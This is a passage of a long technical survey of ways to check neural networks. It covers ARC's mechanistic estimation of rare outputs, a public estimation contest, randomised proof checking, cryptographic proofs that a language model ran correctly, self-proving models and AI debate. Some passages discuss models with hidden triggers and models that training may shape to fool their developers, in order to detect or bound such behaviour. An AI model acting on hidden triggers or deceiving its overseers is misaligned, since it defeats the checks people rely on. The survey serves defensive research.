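ARC has no definition of the third requirement, but Neyman gives an example. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then tests 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because the tests give it information about only those 100 inputs. If the network does always output 1, this estimate is badly wrong. Neyman claims that there would then be a short explanation of why the network always outputs 1, and that G would give the right answer given that explanation.

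### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method for random networks is *cumulant propagation*, which *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops in detail. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer.) The algorithm describes all the activations in a layer at once with a set of summary numbers, then computes the summary numbers for the next layer, without ever running an input through the network.

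These numbers are *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and the covariances between pairs. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

A simple version keeps the first two orders and treats every layer as if its inputs were normally distributed. The multiplication by weights needs no approximation. If W is the table of weights, μ the list of means and Σ the table of variances and covariances, then

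μ becomes Wμ, and Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.

The ReLUs are harder. For a single neuron whose input is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the output has

mean = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Subtracting the square of the mean from the mean square gives the variance. For the covariance of two different neurons, the algorithm uses a shortcut and multiplies the old covariance by each neuron's chance of being on.

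Here is a network small enough to do by hand. The inputs x and y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and

s₁ = x, s₂ = 0.6x + 0.8y,

h₁ = ReLU(s₁), h₂ = ReLU(s₂), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

Both s₁ and s₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formulas give h₁ and h₂ each a mean of 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5, so each has a variance of 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. Each ReLU is on half the time, so their covariance becomes 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15.

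In the next layer, h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2(0.15) = 0.382. If we treat it as normal and use the first formula again, the average output is 0.399 × √0.382 ≈ 0.247.

The true average is 0.178, so the estimate is almost 40% too high. The shortcut causes part of the error, since the real covariance is 0.180, but most of it comes from the bell curve. For about 35% of inputs, both ReLUs are off and h₁ − h₂ is exactly zero, whereas a bell curve has no spike at zero.

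Both errors shrink as networks get wider. A neuron's total is much closer to a bell curve when it adds up hundreds of activations, and any two neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related, with a typical covariance around 1/√n for width n. Keeping higher-order cumulants corrects much of the remaining error, but there are many of them. Counting each ordering separately, a layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 covariances, 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. When the highest order they track is the third or above, Wu and colleagues can store it in a compressed form, which cuts running time by a factor of about n.

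The covariance shortcut is inaccurate when a neuron is paired with itself. It would have put the variance of h₁ at 0.25 instead of 0.341, and this kind of error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, because a neuron is always perfectly correlated with itself. Wu and colleagues therefore compute such terms separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

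### Results on random networks

For any fixed number of layers and a wide enough network, the algorithm provably reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², since it needs 1/ε² runs and each run multiplies tables with n² entries. The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of n, up to constants. The theorem covers activation functions that are polynomials, which ReLU is not, though the researchers believe they could extend it. It also applies only when the target accuracy is fairly demanding, with ε² no larger than about 1/n².

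The experiments used ReLU networks with random weights, up to 256 neurons wide, and estimated the average value of each output neuron over normally distributed inputs. The reference answer came from about 17 billion samples. With four hidden layers at width 256, the best weight-based algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. A standard refinement of sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

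With eight hidden layers, the algorithm fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Small errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the researchers conjecture that the squared error grows like

(L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order tracked. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth at all. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. These comparisons also count arithmetic operations and not time on a clock. Some operations that are a small fraction of the total currently take up most of the running time, which the researchers expect better code to fix.

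The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test for whether a neuron's value exceeds 3, so that the average output became a probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. Sampling that many runs would usually produce no such event, and at that rarity sampling does worse than always guessing zero.

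Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, it can also guide training. The researchers trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, using only the estimated error and no sampled inputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, so they stop applying once training starts. If that problem can be solved, a developer could train a model to avoid a catastrophe too rare to turn up in a sample.

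These results matter mainly as a starting point, since the average output of a random network is not useful in itself. ARC hopes to begin with a good estimate of the average output for the random weights a network has before training, then update that estimate at each training step. It has similar results for other random problems, such as estimating the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of every one of many random planes. ARC has since described fairly general methods for problems of that type, where the goal is to estimate the average of a product of random terms.

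### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on its algorithms. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs every entry on random networks and counts its arithmetic operations, so faster hardware doesn't help. In the two main phases, the operation budget is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of each network.

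| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Weights | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.5 million | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.1 million | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 16.8 million | 1/64 |

Sampling did better than ARC expected. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Phase 1 networks have a depth-to-width ratio eight times that of the four-layer networks on which ARC's algorithm easily beat sampling. Under the conjectured error formula, a third-order estimate should therefore have about 8³ = 512 times the squared error on Phase 1 networks, which may explain why sampling did better there.

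*A technique census of Phase 1*, which an entrant compiled from other entrants' write-ups with help from a language model, gives measurements that fit this. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. One team traced the problem to errors in the layers' means. In these networks, such an error neither fades nor grows as it passes through later layers, so the new errors from all 32 layers accumulate. Tracking fourth-order cumulants required more memory than a machine with 122 gigabytes could provide.

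The entrants who stayed with sampling found ways to get more accuracy from each run. The contest networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. The effect of an input's length can therefore be calculated exactly, and only its direction has to be tested. Several teams independently replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048, which comes from a known mathematical construction and is spread very evenly through 256-dimensional space. One team calculated that this reduces the expected squared error by about a third compared with the same number of random directions. It also proved that no other fixed set of that size could do noticeably better if its directions are given non-negative weights.

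Many entrants began with mechanistic methods and gave them up. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team's account of its entry, reports that the team spent most of its effort on the analytic approach and that "it was the wrong branch".

 Its final entry, a refined form of sampling, had less than half the error of plain sampling for the same computation.

Mechanistic estimates were still useful for correcting samples. Cipo's Team Puffi estimated the average activations at the ninth layer from the weights and compared them with the averages in its sample. The difference indicated how unrepresentative the sample was, and the team adjusted its final answer to compensate. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that this reduced the final error by 17.6%. The team also entered a purely mechanistic estimator, which at 32 layers had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method but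 about eight times as much as the evenly spread directions.

This record is incomplete because the entrants with the lowest errors published nothing. Two entries at the top of the leaderboard, with errors too low for any published technique to explain, disappeared after a rescoring. AIcrowd also bases the prizes on a final run with unseen networks, not on the public scores.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance, matching the depth-to-width ratio of ARC's successful four-layer experiments. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026. One of them, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averages the two approaches, with 75% of the weight on covariance propagation and 25% on sampling. Its error was about 25% below its baseline on the public test networks. Phase 1 is therefore evidence against the expectation that mechanistic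 methods would win soon, but it is weaker evidence about the best possible algorithm, which may not have been found yet.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

Training makes the problem harder because it selects weights for what they do, so they are no longer typical random numbers. The Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo* in January 2026 to show how hard the problem is even for tiny networks. The family the center has studied longest consists of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

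For the ten-weight network, the six-wedge analysis gives an error rate of about one in 13,000 after a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. ARC's researchers also scored the explanation by its surprise. They counted 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them, and 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four wedges. In each of the other two wedges, the coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per wedge and brings the total to 40 bits.

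ARC calls a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the amount of selection that went into its weights. The total is plausibly no larger here, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal to get such high accuracy.

The 32-weight network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries between its regions to avoid checking each one. Their estimate is roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. They think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

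The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its parts are clear. Two neurons, call them a and b, keep track of the largest number so far. When a new number x arrives, they change to approximately

a ← ReLU(a + b), b ← ReLU(x − a − b).

If the list begins 3, 1, 5, then a and b are 0 and 3 after the first number, 3 and 0 after the second, and 3 and 2 after the third. The sum of a and b is always the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative), and b is how much the latest number raised that maximum.

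Three more neurons compute something similar, and two of them leave out one of the recent numbers. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC's researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design. Eleven of the 16 remain unexplained, and most of those have many strong connections. The researchers also haven't worked out how the errors in their approximate description add up, and they can't derive the 95.3% from the part of the mechanism they can describe.

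They publicly challenged others to derive an estimate of this network's accuracy from its weights that is as good as sampling with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so they suggest adding random noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments under the post. One found a linear formula that closely fits the activations of four neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that the network becomes perfectly accurate if every number except the two largest is set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. This reader also noticed that the ReLUs switch on and off in a fairly stable sequence after a large number arrives. Once that sequence is known, the calculation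 is linear and much easier to analyse. Both analyses rely partly on watching the network run, and neither reader's comments include the accuracy estimate deduced from the weights that the challenge requires.

The results for random networks don't directly apply to the AlgZoo networks, which reuse the same weights each time they read a number. Neyman expects such networks to be much harder to estimate even when their weights are random. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View*, Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

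### Rare outputs of small language models

In an earlier ARC project, Hilton and his colleagues compared two kinds of method for estimating the chance of outputs too rare to find by plain sampling. They used small trained transformer language models with one to four layers.

In *importance sampling*, the tester searches for inputs that produce the rare output, draws those inputs more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for the extra draws. Suppose an input that triggers the output has a natural chance of one in a million, and the tester draws it one time in ten. Each hit counts as 1/100,000 of a hit. In 100 draws the tester expects ten hits, which gives (10 × 1/100,000)/100, or one in a million. The correction is exact, but the search has to find the triggering inputs first.

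The other kind, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't require finding inputs that produce the rare output. It fits a distribution to the network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, then extends the tail to the point where the rare output would appear.

Both did better than plain sampling, but the method that did best on trained networks, importance sampling, is still a form of sampling. It would be of little use against the most worrying failures, such as a trigger based on a hash function, because the search would have no gradual signs that an input is getting closer to the rare output.

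### Structure that only training reveals

A network might have a good explanation that is impossible to find from its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that people can learn nothing useful from its code that they couldn't learn by running it. Winer points out that analysing a network's weights would be hopeless if someone had scrambled them this way. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble weights, but ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case.

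Its plan is to run a second algorithm alongside training that builds up the explanation by recording each piece of structure as it forms. Neyman calls this the "train and explain" version of the principle. The second algorithm has access to every random choice and every update to the weights, and may use about as much computation as the training itself. Anyone who has only the finished weights, such as a person who downloads an open-weight model, couldn't use this method without the developer's training records.

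In the Alignment Research Center's version of the principle, the estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true, as a proof verifier would. Sometimes it couldn't. For example, if training tried many sets of weights and kept an unusually unlucky one, the explaining algorithm, which has access to the training process, could report this but not prove it. Neyman accepts this because the accuracy guarantee applies to the whole process, averaged over the randomness of training. Making every explanation checkable would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the number of weights, which he doesn't expect to be feasible in practice. Anyone relying on the estimate therefore has to trust the explaining algorithm as well.

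The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" matters here too. Neyman's rough test is whether a method avoids random sampling. The contest's 66,048 evenly spread directions could pass, since they need not be chosen at random. But the method still runs the network on some inputs and assumes that the rest behave similarly, which is what ARC wants to avoid. Winer allows an estimator to choose inputs at random as long as it draws no conclusions about the others. Until someone settles the definition, researchers can check whether a method beats sampling, but they must use their judgement about whether it would also catch a hidden trigger.

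### Inputs that have no formula

Every successful estimate so far assumes that the inputs follow a known formula, such as a normal distribution, but the messages people send to a chatbot don't follow one. Researchers can't work out from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, for example, so they have to measure it.

Winer argues in the Alignment Research Center's overview that this kind of sampling is acceptable because training has optimised the model, but not the outside world, to look good to its developers and possibly to fool them. ARC would therefore learn about the inputs from examples and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown centre. A researcher can use the examples to estimate the centre, then calculate the model's average output over the whole curve. This is more accurate than running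 the model on the same examples and averaging its outputs. Real text would be far more complicated to describe and might require another neural network that generates it. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned in 2026 as its executive director to work on this programme. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanations is much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is superhuman in every area makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

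## Randomised checking of long computations

ARC's estimates save work by giving up the certainty of proof. Another way to save work is to keep the proof but check only randomly chosen parts of it.

Checking random steps does not work for an ordinary proof. Suppose a proof has a billion steps, one of them false, and a reader has time to check 1,000 picked at random. The chance of picking the false one is one in a million. To catch it half the time, the reader would have to check half a billion steps. One false step is enough to ruin the proof, because everything after it may depend on it.

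Random checks work well only when an error shows up in many places. Computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to rewrite a computation so that even the smallest error makes a large share of the possible checks fail.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test a claim that a table C is the product of two tables A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The tester picks a list r of n random 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr, which are always equal if the claim is true. Because Br is a list, computing it first means the tester never has to multiply two tables together.

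For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product C has 51 as its last number. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), because r multiplies the wrong number by zero. Two of the four possible lists reveal the error.

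A check with a random list r of 0s and 1s detects a wrong C at least half the time. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero number in some column j. With the other entries of r fixed, switching the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes at least one number in Dr, so at least one of the two values makes Dr nonzero and reveals the error. After 20 rounds with fresh random lists, a wrong C passes every check with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

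With n = 4,096, each round requires multiplying a table by a list three times, which takes about 5 × 10^7 single-number multiplications. Twenty rounds take about 10^9, while multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about 7 × 10^10.

This guarantee holds for every possible C, even one designed to deceive, whereas the 3/N rule covers only inputs like the tested ones. The only condition is that whoever supplies C can't predict r. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C.

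### The sum-check protocol

Checking each step of a long computation separately would save much less work. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary proof to a book, which a reader can check but can't question. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* argues for a claim, and a weaker *verifier* asks unpredictable questions and decides whether to accept the claim. The protocol has *soundness* if the verifier has at most a stated small probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does.

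The sum-check protocol is for claims about a sum with a huge number of terms. A small example is the polynomial

g(x, y, z) = x + 2xy + yz,

where x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. The prover claims that the eight possible values add up to 10.

The prover adds up the values over y and z only, leaving x open, and sends the result, 8x + 1. The verifier computes its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 9, and checks that they add up to 10. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 5. The formula gives 41, so the prover now has to show that the four values of g(5, y, z) add up to 41.

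Next the prover keeps y as a variable and sends 21y + 10. At y = 0 and y = 1 this equals 10 and 31, which add up to 41. The verifier picks y = 3, where the polynomial equals 73. For the last variable, the prover sends 3z + 35, which equals 35 at z = 0 and 38 at z = 1, and these add up to 73. The verifier picks z = 7, where this polynomial equals 56, and then computes g(5, 3, 7) = 5 + 30 + 21 = 56 itself. The two values match, so the verifier accepts.

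Suppose the prover claims that the total is 11. Sending 8x + 1 would expose the lie, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 9x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at x = 0. At x = 5 the false line gives 46 while the true sum is 41, so the prover still has a false claim to defend. The same thing happens in each round, until the verifier computes g directly and finds that the numbers don't match.

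Real versions do clock arithmetic with a very large prime number p of hours, which keeps the numbers from growing. If g has k variables and no variable has a power above d, the prover gets away with a false claim with probability at most

kd/p.

With 30 variables, d = 1 and p around two billion, this is about one in 70 million. The sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier looks at only 30 straight lines and one value of g. The prover still has to add up all the terms.

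Sum-check also works where short certificates probably don't exist, such as for proving that some logic puzzles have no solution. People can write a polynomial that equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other assignment, then use sum-check to show that its values over all assignments add up to zero. The verifier does a modest amount of work and has a tiny chance of error. But for a puzzle with 100 variables, a prover who simply followed the protocol would have to add up about 10^30 terms.

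### Proofs in which every error spreads

According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, anyone can rewrite an ordinary proof as a longer one that a verifier can judge with 99% accuracy by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen letters. That number stays the same however long the proof is.

The rewriting relies on codes that spread out errors. Suppose part of a proof consists of the numbers 2, 3 and 6. The parabola t² + 2 passes through them at t = 0, 1 and 2, and the prover writes down its height at 1,000 points instead of three. Changing the 6 to a 7 gives a different parabola, and two different parabolas meet in at most two points. At least 998 of the 1,000 heights therefore change, so a verifier who compares one random height almost always notices the change.

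A cheating prover could write down heights that don't lie on any parabola, so the verifier also needs a random test to detect this. The rules of the proof become equations between such curves, so a false step makes equations fail at most of the points instead of just one.

This works only if the prover cannot change the proof after learning which letters the verifier wants to read. In practice, the prover first sends a *commitment*, a short string computed from the proof with a hash function, and later reveals the requested letters with evidence that they match it. The prover can also compute the verifier's random choices by hashing all the messages so far, so the verifier doesn't have to send any questions. The result is a *succinct* proof, a single file that takes far less work to check than rerunning the computation would.

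Removing the live verifier weakens the guarantee. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves soundness only for the interactive version of a protocol built on sum-check. It cites Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, who showed how to construct, for any hash function, a special circuit for which the non-interactive version accepts a false statement. Ordinary computations don't look like those circuits, but the security of a succinct proof still depends on an assumption about its hash function.

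### Proving that a language model ran correctly

People who send a prompt to a company's model can't see which model answers. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out, a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model. The company can commit to its weights once and then use succinct proofs to show that those weights produced each answer.

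Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In June 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still described such systems as early-stage infrastructure. Two much faster systems appeared that autumn.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that runs on a single graphics processor. It first runs the model and commits to the weights and intermediate results, more than 10^11 numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens. It then works backwards, layer by layer, from the answer to the prompt. Each number in a product of two tables is a sum, so sum-check can reduce a claim about a layer's output to claims about its inputs. For operations that aren't sums and products, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each result appears in a fixed table. The commitment uses the same kind of code as the parabola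 example, and the verifier opens it at 153 random places.

In clock arithmetic with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11, so a prover could pass off 11 as the ordinary sum of 40 and 30. To prevent this, Solberg's system also proves limits on the size of the numbers, so that no calculation can wrap around.

The table gives results for three open-weight models. The checking times are for one core of an ordinary processor.

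| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proving time divided by running time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 93 seconds | 50 | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 seconds | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 122 seconds | 53 | 165 MiB | 27 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 669 seconds | 50 | 477 MiB | 56 seconds |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 85 seconds | 17 | 106 MiB | 20 seconds |
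| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 266 seconds | 21 | 220 MiB | 30 seconds |

(The ratios for the last model look low partly because Solberg's software runs that model slowly.)

Producing the proof always takes more computation than producing the answer, though in theory the difference can be small. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that the provers in two well-known protocols may need only a constant or logarithmic factor more time than the computation. For Sable, the constant is still large, but the proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public prices.

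Checking the proof takes far less computation than running the model, but it can take longer. For the first row of the table, running the model takes roughly 1.3 × 10^14 multiplications, one per weight and token. The verifier does about 11 million multiplications and 4.2 million hashing steps, and it doesn't need the weights. But the model runs in 1.9 seconds on the graphics processor, so anyone with similar hardware and a copy of these open weights could rerun it faster than check the proof. Solberg estimates that better software would bring the checking time down to a few seconds.

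Proofs can be much smaller. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check.

The largest model so far is Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion weights, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. According to Solberg, Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds on one graphics processor and produces an 18.8-megabyte proof per request. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

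Kimi K3.1 Pro has only seven times as many weights as Maverick. These proofs can handle models of about this size because each proof covers a single run, while a neural network solver has to cover every input in a region.

### What a proof of a run leaves out

A proof that a model ran correctly doesn't show that the model is any good. If a model has a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, the prover can still produce a valid proof that the model ran as its weights specify, even when it misbehaves.

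The proof also covers only the function that people wrote down. Because rounded results can vary between runs, Solberg replaced the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that gives the same result every time. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scores 81.8%, against 83.2% for the original. A company that wants to use these proofs has to serve the whole-number version.

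FlashProve's formal statement is narrower. Solberg notes that by default each proof covers a single token, and that a truncated reply passes as a complete one. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they only tested the programs that implement it, so those programs are part of the trusted base.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids altering the model by returning to spot checks. The company runs its model as usual and commits to the intermediate results, and the prover then shows that a few hundred randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error. Swapping in a cheaper model makes nearly every piece wrong, so the checks catch it. But at the default setting, the company could skip just under half of the computation in every response without being likely to get caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of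 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. A single wrong step would almost certainly go unnoticed, as in the proof with a billion steps.

### Checking a certificate without seeing it

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This person can make experts practically certain that the proof exists while revealing nothing about it except an upper limit on its length.

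FlashProve is zero-knowledge, so a company can use it without revealing its model's weights. Sable isn't, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide a solver's certificate, which is useful because the certificate may reveal trade secrets about the solver or the design it was checking. ZKUNSAT turns each clause of a certificate for a logic problem into a polynomial with one root for each alternative in the clause. Each step of the certificate then becomes an equation between polynomials, which the verifier can check using only commitments to those polynomials.

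The main limit is memory. One line of a certificate may combine many clauses, but ZKUNSAT splits it into steps that combine two at a time, and the prover has to commit to every intermediate clause. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these extra clauses by giving every line exactly 16 steps. Longer lines are split and shorter ones are padded by combining a clause with itself, so the verifier can't tell how long the original lines were. With 32 gigabytes of memory and a limit of about seven hours, this raised the number of certificates checked from 220 to 357 out of 510.

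The puzzles came from a 2002 competition because newer puzzles tend to have much larger certificates. Hiding a certificate doesn't shorten the check, because the prover and verifier still go through every step together. Karthikeyan and colleagues mention another system, ZK-ProVer, which greatly reduces the verifier's work but can need ten times as much memory.

Neural network solvers could probably use similar methods, because checking a Farkas vector takes only multiplication and addition. In related work, *iSMC* (2026) uses an interactive proof to certify the results of a model checker, a program that tests whether a design meets its specification.

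### Models that prove their own answers

A proof that a model ran correctly doesn't show that its answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum) proposes training a model to act as the prover and convince a verifier that each answer is right. The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for the task, and it doesn't examine the model's weights.

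Their experiments use the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Asked about 48 and 18, the model should answer 6 and supply two more numbers, −1 and 3, because

48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6.

The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both 48 and 18. Any number that divides both also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no whole numbers a and b would have worked, because 48a + 18b is always a multiple of 6.

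The guarantee applies to each answer, while a test score measures only average accuracy. The model can fail to give a valid proof even when its answer is right, and the user then has no guarantee. Training therefore has to teach the model to prove its answers as well as find them.

The approach works only on tasks for which someone can write a verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the verifier as fixed and manually specified. Mathematicians know how to write a program that checks a greatest common divisor, but nobody can write one that checks whether a piece of advice is harmless.

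### Certifying a compact proof

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that research on verifiable machine learning has mostly proved that individual computations were done correctly, rather than proving statistical guarantees about models. The accuracy bounds for the max-of-four transformer are guarantees about a model, and each comes from running an ordinary program, C, on the weights. A prover could therefore certify that C returns a bound of 95.3% for the weights behind a given commitment.

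For the cubic proof, this would provide secrecy but wouldn't save any time. C takes about 34 million operations, and a computer can probably run it faster than it could check a succinct proof. Only people who have the weights can run C now, but with a zero-knowledge proof a company could convince outsiders of the bound without showing them the weights. The outsiders would still need to check the mathematical argument that C never overstates the accuracy. That argument holds for any weights, so the company could publish it, perhaps with a proof in Lean. If the argument had to stay secret too, *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) cites zkPi, a system for proving Lean theorems in zero knowledge. C would also have to use whole-number arithmetic or round every result in the safe direction.

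ARC's plan to build up an explanation during training raises a similar problem, since outsiders would have to trust that the explaining algorithm ran as described. A proof of training might remove that need, but such proofs are at an early stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for models with up to 13 billion weights, but these are sums of the times for separate operations, and it does not prove a complete training run.

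Running the max-of-four model on every input by brute force takes about 2^47 operations, which is close to the number of multiplications in Sable's run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens. A similar prover could plausibly certify the model's exact accuracy of 99.92% in minutes, with a check that takes seconds. The result would be tighter than any of the compact proofs, but it would not require anyone to understand anything about the model.

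This weakens the link that Gross and colleagues draw between short proofs and understanding, because a succinct proof of the brute-force computation would count as short by their measure. It has some chance of being wrong, so it isn't a proof in their strict sense, but few people would care about a chance of one in 2^100. To keep the measure meaningful, researchers would have to count the work of running C, whoever does it.

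That work still limits what anyone can prove. No prover could finish the brute-force computation for the model that picks the largest of 20 numbers. The cubic proof is feasible for this model because people worked out how it finds its answer.

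## Debate and prover training when the judge cannot read the whole argument

When nobody can write a program to check an answer, a verifier can still ask people to judge it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement. A weak judge may still be able to check such computations if two provers with opposite aims help it.

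### One path through a large argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

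A large argument is usually a tree, in which each claim depends on several smaller ones. The judge sees a single path down the tree, because in each round the critic picks one sub-claim to dispute. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20 (1,048,576). Suppose the prover claims 82,026. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to its total. The correct counts, 43,390 and 38,635, don't, so at least one of the prover's counts must be wrong, and the critic disputes that one. The prover then splits that half again, and after 20 rounds the two sides disagree about a single number. The judge does 20 additions and one primality test, instead of about a million tests.

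In general, a judge whose time is limited to a fixed power of the question's length can settle any question in the class PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer with its memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length, however long it took. A judge who hears only one side's answer and checks it directly is limited to NP, the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof.

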